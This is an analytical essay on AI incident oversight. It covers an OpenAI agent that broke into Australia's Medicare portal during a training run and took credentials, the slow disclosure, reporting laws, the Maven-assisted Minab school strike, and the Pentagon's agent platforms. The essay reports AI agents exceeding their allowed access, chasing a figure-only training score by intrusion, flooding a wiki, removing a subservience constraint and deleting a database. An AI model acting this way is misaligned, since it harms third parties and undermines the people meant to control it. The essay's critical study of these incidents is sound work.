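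The model had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare portal and looked through technical files and source code, still searching for the figure. OpenAI says it did not authorise any of this.

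The model ran commands on the portal's server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that it had obtained no personal details.

OpenAI's statement also covers less clear-cut cases at three other Australian bodies. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool and received internal settings and logs from it. At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey totals. OpenAI could not tell how much of this the department had meant to leave open. The material agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public.

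The model did not have to be malicious to do this. If a training run scores only the final figure, an agent gets the same score whether it breaks into a server to get that figure or finds it in a published table. The fruit-fly benchmark had the same weakness, but the invalid method there affected only the laboratory's own data.

### Ninety-seven days

The dates below are in Australian time. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

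| Date | What happened | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the national cyber security centre receives a report | 4 |
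| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 4 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 5 |

OpenAI took 83 of the 97 days to notice the break-in and then report it. The government took the other 14, partly to confirm and repair the weakness, which a government would reasonably want to do before making it public.

A legal reporting deadline normally starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. A 72-hour rule would have cut the time OpenAI took to report after that point from 29 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI became aware. It could even discourage companies from reviewing old runs, since they would only have to report incidents they knew about.

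OpenAI began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs only after a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It had records of what the agent had done in June, but nobody had noticed the break-in at the time. The review covered "billions" of runs. OpenAI later said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the work, with AI models helping to search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

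At that scale, even very rare failures add up. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If there were two billion runs and one bad run per organisation, about one run in 20 million went wrong. Checking a random 1% of runs would mean reading 20 million of them to find about one of the 100 bad ones. Automatic alerts for particular actions, such as running commands on somebody else's server, would be more likely to catch them.

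### Harm to people who never chose the agent

Services Australia had not chosen OpenAI's agent or agreed to any terms. It could not see the agent's task or plan, and could restrict or stop it only through its website's ordinary defences. Agents also have no standard identifier, so even an alert administrator might have mistaken the agent for a human hacker. By contrast, when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Lemkin knew which agent had done it and which company to complain to.

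Under the four conditions, only OpenAI was in a position to oversee the agent. It could have restricted the agent's internet access, and only it could connect the commands on the server to the model and the research question. Services Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it about the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

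This doesn't clear Services Australia of blame. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and a human intruder could presumably have used the same weakness and gone unnoticed too. Two years earlier, national auditors had found the agency's handling of cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Better security might have kept the agent out, and better monitoring might have revealed an intruder in June, but even with both, the agency might still not have known who was responsible or what the intruder wanted.

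Many organisations have far fewer resources. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and published their account on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

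Fortune (2026) also reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. The researchers could investigate because the agents had left their posts on a public site. Outsiders had no such evidence from the Medicare portal, so they probably would not have learned of the incident if OpenAI had stayed silent.

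### What happened to the warning

A minister tabled almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. They show that OpenAI's message to Services Australia arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, and that staff found it about 35 hours later during a "daily sweep".

OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although it also wrote that its model had used the weakness to read internal files and create a test file. After the weekend, staff began checking whether the weakness was real, and the agency's head of cyber security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". The model had already been inside the system 12 weeks earlier, but the agency responded in a way that would be sensible for an ordinary tip-off, which usually describes something an attacker could do.

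Once they started, the technical staff worked through the night, and they confirmed the weakness five days after the email. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute would have been well placed to explain why an AI company was reporting a break-in by its own model. By then, government staff were also worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before they were ready.

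Albanese ordered a review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the one agency.

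A named contact at each large AI company and each government would have avoided much of this, but would have saved days rather than weeks, because most of the delay came before OpenAI sent the email.

### The incidents OpenAI has published

After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. It published the first six reports under those rules on 16 September, along with a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). One of the six involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

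In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of these as "critical" and had discovered them only months after they happened. The Australian incident was therefore not the only one that OpenAI discovered late.

OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so the list can't show how often its agents misbehave. A rival that published nothing would look safer. Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites. The company told the Australian inquiry that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

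### Which reporting duties would have applied

Several laws already require companies to report incidents within a set time, but on the known facts, none of the main ones clearly covered this case.

| Duty | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Did it cover the Medicare portal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's data-breach scheme | The organisation holding the data, to the privacy regulator and the people affected | Up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable | No, because there is no evidence that the agent reached personal information |
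| The EU's data protection regulation | The organisation responsible for the data, to its regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware | No, for the same reason, and because the agency is Australian |
| The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not, because the model was internal and the server was outside the EU |
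| California's frontier AI law | The developer, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Probably not, because the law is mainly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks |

Data-breach laws require whoever holds the data to report a breach. This makes sense when a company loses its customers' records, but in this case OpenAI knew about the intrusion and Services Australia, which held the data, did not. Even if the agent had copied patient records in June, Services Australia could not have reported it until somebody noticed.

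The European code and the Californian law place the duty on the developer, which suits this case better. OpenAI has signed the code, which is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Act is itself limited in scope. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a statistics server falls far short of that threshold.

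If the deadlines had applied from 12 August, a report would have been due by 17 August under the European code and by 27 August under California's law. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 24 days after the first date and 14 days after the second. Both reports would have gone to official bodies overseas. Neither set of rules requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent has entered, so a developer could meet every deadline in the table without doing so.

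### Whether to wait for the facts

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed contacting those affected because "we wanted to understand more of the facts." There is a reasonable argument for waiting, since the other three Australian cases show how hard it can be to tell an intrusion from unusual use of a public tool. A company that had to report within hours would send many false alarms, and an agency's security staff might start to skim them, as users do with permission prompts. A rushed report can also get facts wrong and mislead investigators.

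But even after the 29-day wait, Services Australia did not get an accurate account. OpenAI's first email said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its public statement 19 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that doesn't know an intruder has taken credentials may leave them in use instead of replacing them.

Kwon now accepts that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Reporting in stages would address most of the objection to short deadlines. The developer would first send the affected organisation a short warning saying when the incident happened, which system was involved and whom to contact, with anything uncertain marked. It would report the cause and full extent later. EU data protection law already lets organisations supply information in phases when they cannot provide it all within 72 hours.

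The law would still have to define when the deadline starts running. It would be better to start it when someone at the company has good reason to believe that an agent entered a system without permission than at any suspicious log entry, because a company reviewing billions of runs could hardly comply with the latter. OpenAI had good reason to believe this by 12 August at the latest, so a three-day deadline would have required the first warning by 15 August. The warning should go to the affected organisation as well as to a regulator, because only the organisation can fix the vulnerability.

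### Police, penalties and the planned law

On 24 September Albanese announced a taskforce, the review and a request for urgent advice on whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) and Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI set up its own Australian taskforce. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report of 10 November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident.

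Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are poorly suited to an agent that nobody told to break in. The review therefore asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor would no longer have to prove that someone at the company wanted the break-in, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done. After the incident, OpenAI tightened its network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access, and a court might ask why it had not taken those steps before June.

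The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though several only commit it to "consider" or explore a change. One of these is mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the government also plans independent checks of the most advanced models and a new safety regulator. Albanese said the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, and the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. He did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have broken the new rules.

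OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They are less likely to agree with the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who wants AI executives to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. Personal liability would give executives a strong reason to prevent break-ins, but it might also make them reluctant to search old records for incidents that nobody else knows about, which is how OpenAI found this one.

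The review partly addresses this problem by proposing protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. Australia already limits how agencies may use information that companies share about cyber attacks, and the new protections could work similarly. A company could then report a break-in without prosecutors using its report as evidence against it. The law would still need penalties for failing to report a break-in and for having no system capable of detecting one. Otherwise a developer that never checked its agents' work could avoid both the duty to report and the cost of the search.

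## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

The US military uses AI to help choose targets and plan strikes. People who live near those targets have as little control over the system as Services Australia had over OpenAI's agent, and a mistake can kill them before anyone notices it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person.

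### From a sensor to a strike order

Project Maven began in 2017 because military drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir's software, shows the AI's detections on a shared map alongside other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes how a user gets from a detection to a strike:

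1. The system gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models find possible targets in the images and mark them with yellow boxes.
3. Analysts check the labels.
4. A user selects a target. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to strike.
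5. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drones or other sensors.

Large language models also answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Palantir has connected the detections to AI agents that recommend next steps. Anthropic's Claude supplied the language functions up to the start of the war. Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

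Maven is therefore a decision-support system: it finds, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. The analysts' check in step three works best for something a camera has just detected, such as a truck. A fixed target, such as a naval base, may instead come from an intelligence record written years ago. If that record is wrong, the recommendation will be wrong even if every AI label is correct.

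The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks during the Iran campaign (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Stanley wrote that the systems had also cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Stanley did not define either measure of time, so "seconds" may describe one step, such as passing a detection to a weapons planner, rather than the whole process leading to a strike.

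In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is also widely quoted, but it does not measure how many people reviewed targets in the Iran war.

### The school beside the naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school's separate entrances were added between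 mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The site had looked different from a military compound for about nine years before the strike.

Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. This suggests that the attackers aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it because they missed the base.

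Counts of the dead differ:

- The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, also gives at least 157 dead, with at least 95 wounded.
- Amnesty International counted 156, including more than 120 children.
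- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent.

Some of the confusion may come from the number 168. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people were killed, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children were killed.

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. By 12 March a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military had opened a formal investigation, according to an NPR report from Michigan Public (2026). In May, CENTCOM's commander said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base.

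### What the UN mission concluded

The UN Human Rights Council set up the fact-finding mission in 2022 to examine abuses in Iran, and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The mission's September 2026 report covers both Iran's treatment of its own people and the American strikes.

The mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building in Minab and had failed to verify properly what it was. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as calling this failure "beyond mere negligence". The mission called the US reckless and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that it had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes the mission as making a different charge, that the US had made a civilian object the object of an attack.

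Someone can aim at a building on purpose without knowing that it is a school. The mission's finding of recklessness means that the attackers didn't do enough to find out before they struck. The mission also used the standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply, so it presumably had no access to American targeting records. But its conclusion doesn't depend on whether software or an analyst put the school on the target list, because the duty to verify a target is the same in both cases.

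### What officials told Bloomberg and CNN

Most of what has been reported about AI's part in the strike comes from people who spoke to journalists about the Pentagon's unpublished review. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes relays them, said that military records still labelled the school site as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Ведомости, adds that nobody had updated the satellite images in time.

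Three of CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different people or stages. But they point to different faults, because staff who dismiss an alert already know of a possible problem, which staff who trust a recommendation too much may not look for.

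The intelligence may have been old because few people were keeping it current. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China. An official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years.

Maven's contribution to the mistake is still unclear. If it only passed on a wrong record, people compiling a target list by hand might also have included the school. If it ranked the site highly, or showed the label without showing how old the evidence was, its design made the mistake more likely. Outsiders also don't know who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen, or whether the alerts CNN described appeared in Maven or in another program.

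The review could answer these questions. Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official told CNN that the later delay was due to a need to examine the events further. In July AP (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. In October Representative Jason Crow asked the defense secretary for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date.

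### Whether a human decided

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, gave his personal assessment in October that AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, because a Maven user has to order a strike, and Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out this one.

The four conditions for oversight require more from that person than a final decision. Whoever approved the target had control, because they could have refused. If the record showed an IRGC facility and the images were old, that person had little chance to observe what was there. The specialists who might have known what to look for had not assessed the site. A human still made the decision, but may have believed the target was a naval facility and not known that children were inside.

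CNN's account weakens this defence of the individual, because an alert about old intelligence is a reason to stop and check. The behaviour it describes also goes beyond ordinary automation bias, since staff would have been overriding the software's warning instead of accepting its advice. Better training about the limits of AI might help people who trust recommendations too readily, but it would do little for staff who know the evidence is old and think their commanders want the list finished.

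Blame could easily fall on whoever gave the final approval, even though other people had left the record uncorrected for years and weakened the civilian-harm team. An analyst with only minutes could not have reversed those decisions. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this risk, although a person who ignored repeated warnings would have had some control.

### How long a reviewer could spend on each target

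Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time available to intervene, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of reviewers. If R people each spend h hours a day on review for D days, and one person reviews each of T targets, the average time per target is:

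R × h × D / T

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after one month. The table assumes a 30-day month and ten hours of review per person per day. Its reviewer numbers are invented because the real number is not public.

| Reviewers | Time per target over the month | Time per target if all first-day review took place that day |
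|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 1 hour |
| 400 | 9 hours 14 minutes | 4 hours |

A target can contain many buildings. If planners counted the 13 structures at Minab as one target, 100 reviewers would have had about 11 minutes for each structure. Requiring a second, independent review would halve that time.

The last column is a worst case, because planners prepare the targets for the first day of a war in advance. With three weeks to prepare, 100 reviewers could have spent 21 hours on each of 1,000 targets, more than enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old record. The list of potential targets was probably much longer than the list of targets struck. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites Washington Post reporting that planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and that the files on each target contained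 large amounts of intelligence, some of it years old. But the school was a first-day target and its surroundings had changed long before, so a shortage of people to check old files beforehand explains the mistake better than a shortage of seconds on the day.

Faster software can still indirectly create pressure to shorten human review. Suppose staff once took four hours to assemble a list of targets and one hour to check it, so checking took a fifth of the total time. If software assembles the list in five minutes, the same hour of checking takes 92% of the total, and a commander who wants to go faster has little else to cut. Bloomberg's sources said that work on proposed-target lists had gone from taking hours in earlier conflicts to taking minutes.

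Striking more targets also causes more mistakes unless the error rate falls. If one target in 1,000 is a civilian site that reviewers have missed, a campaign against 13,000 targets will hit 13 such sites. CSIS describes the first day's pace as ten times what was possible before Maven. At that pace, the share of wrong targets would have to fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the daily number of mistaken strikes the same.

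### Early use of Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to measure how AI targeting affected civilians in one of Maven's first deployments. It uses Airwars' records to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below use the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

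| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, roughly 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from the higher toll per strike. The change from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be chance, because it compares about nine strikes with about 31.

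Comparing strikes before and after Maven arrived can't isolate its effect, because much else changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without AI.

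A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can make this comparison. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths. The investigation's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, fits the data. However, looser rules could have masked a modest improvement in accuracy.

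Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's AI correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but people still had to work out who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

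The first Maven models often failed even to detect objects correctly. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, they got fewer than 30% right, and at times fewer than 10%, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that the investigation cites. Those figures describe technology from almost a decade ago, so they are poor evidence about the system the military used in Iran.

### The case for Maven

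Defenders of Maven can point out that militaries had bad target records long before they used AI. The wall and separate entrances at Minab were in place before Project Maven began. In 1999 a US bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. By the official American account, planners had used outdated maps and databases and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. Several reviews missed the error, and no AI had recommended the target.

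AI could also improve verification. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that gathers the data could give them far more time for checking. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so software may be the only practical way to detect that a building on a list of thousands has gained a wall, new entrances and a playground.

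Commanders keep the authority to refuse a recommendation, and Maven can show them nearby civilians on the same map as the target. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. But the performance figures that CSIS presents measure speed, volume and staffing, and do not compare how often reviewers approve a wrong target with and without Maven.

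Much of the disagreement is about whether a military uses the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Former officials also said that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Both remarks suggest that Maven's accuracy matters less than how many people the Pentagon assigns to check its output and how fast it requires them to work.

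### After the strike

On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In a statement in May, Stanley said Maven had more than 50,000 users and asked how the department could extend this kind of AI-enabled warfare to over three million. Stanley did not mention Minab or the checking of old target records in the statement.

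Because the review is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which changes to targeting procedure it recommends or which ones commanders have already made. One likely change is wider use of AI to check intelligence. A program could compare the newest image of each site with its record and flag any site that has changed or whose record is older than a set limit. If it flagged 10% of 13,000 targets and each flag took a specialist four hours to resolve, the work would take 5,200 hours. A team of about 17 people, small for a campaign of this size, could finish it in a month of ten-hour days.

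The check would need evidence from outside the record, since a model that reads "IRGC facility" in the same database will repeat the mistake. It would also miss civilian uses that don't show on satellite images, such as a clinic inside an old barracks. If CNN's sources are right, the military already had alerts and staff ignored them. It would be harder to ignore a hold that keeps a flagged target off the strike list until a named specialist clears it. Replit's separate databases similarly protect a user better than a code freeze typed in capital letters. But a hold needs specialists with the time and authority to clear the flags, and according to Bloomberg the Pentagon had been cutting that team.

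## The Pentagon's agents and the office meant to oversee them

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has too few people to supervise AI, and not only in targeting. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its three million personnel access to commercial AI models. Since March 2026 they have been able to build their own agents there, and in June the department launched a separate network of agents to search intelligence for commanders. The central office that guides the safe use of these tools had filled three of its ten posts for that work by February 2026.

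### Agents that staff build for themselves

Google's Agent Designer, one of the tools on GenAI.mil, requires no programming. A user describes a task in ordinary language, a chatbot asks questions to clarify what the user wants, and the tool writes the agent. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can carry out multi-step tasks and draw on various data sources, and users can share them with their teams for immediate use.

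Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that some of the most popular agents draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation would require. A person is supposed to review each draft. Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, also told Congress about agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a mistake could matter much more than in a routine report.

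Counts of these agents vary widely. Stanley said in May that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 through what the department calls its Agent Factory. But an official had already told Breaking Defense that staff had built more than 103,000 by mid-April, less than five weeks after Agent Designer's launch. Stanley's count of deployed agents may exclude those that people built but never used. The newest figure, more than half a million, comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool.

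Many of the agents probably do very little. By mid-April staff had recorded 1.1 million sessions, each being one person's single use of one agent. That is about 11 sessions per agent, and since a popular agent can account for thousands, many others must have had only a handful. The total number of agents therefore overstates how many need close supervision, but it doesn't show which ones do.

The agents are formally authorised to handle unclassified information. The official described this as evidence of rigorous security controls. It may well be, but an agent that keeps a document secure can still make mistakes in it, such as misstating a legal rule.

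Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that the department also plans to extend advanced models beyond unclassified work to its secret and top-secret networks. Mazol said 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another senior official, so the number of users is uncertain.

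### Agent Network and the options it presents

The department launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The contractors are Palantir, which also supplies Maven, and Lumbra, whose technology coordinates AI agents.

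The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. By that description, Agent Network is a decision-support system like Maven, and nothing on the public record contradicts the department's statement.

But the assurance covers only the last step. To reduce many reports to a few options, the agents have to judge which developments matter and which courses of action to leave out. A commander who can reject bad options still can't consider ones the agents left out. Likewise, the students in Skitka's experiment often missed events that their automated aid didn't announce. Commanders using Agent Network would need some way to see what the agents had discarded, at least for the most serious decisions.

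The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, but its announcement doesn't name who will do any of it.

### The January 2026 strategy

Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in an AI strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, dates the memo to 9 January 2026 and describes its aim as an "AI-first" fighting force. Another project, Enterprise Agents, is meant to work out how to develop and deploy office agents quickly and securely.

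The memo from the Department of War (2026) requires each project to show senior officials its progress every month and to hold a first demonstration with users within six months. Agent Network's first demonstration was therefore due by 9 July, two weeks after its launch. Hegseth also told Stanley's team to define "deployment velocity metrics" for the projects and report on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

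The strategy also calls for measures of how new AI affects military missions, so officials have to report on more than speed. Still, a project leader who has to show progress every month has a reason to put off testing that might delay the next demonstration.

### What the auditors examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. On 14 October 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, which looks at whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on "responsible AI", the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy. The audit began in September 2024. It draws on official guidance, staffing and planning records, statements by officials, and a survey of ten parts of the department, which GAO calls components.

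Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), writes department-wide guidance and provides services such as training. The components, such as the Army or Cyber Command, carry out the guidance and have to find the staff and money to do it. This division makes sense in principle, because a targeting unit and an accounts department need different checks. It also means the CDAO can't tell from its guidance what any component is doing.

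As of February 2026, the department had reported 378 AI use cases to the CDAO. A use case is a specific situation in which the department uses AI, and GAO gives Maven as an example. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that CDAO officials were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher.

The weaknesses GAO found at the centre were mostly ordinary administrative ones. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives the details:

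- A 2023 memo authorised ten responsible-AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Three were filled in February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely that the office would fill the rest while it was being reorganised.
- A 2022 plan divided the work of putting responsible AI into practice into 64 "lines of effort". In April 2026, 29 of them were unfinished.
- The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter that says who does what or how often it should meet.

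Officials blamed the gap in meetings on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Meanwhile, four components ran into problems that they said they could have handled better together. The Air Force, for example, was building its own system for governing AI and had trouble getting other components' practices to learn from.

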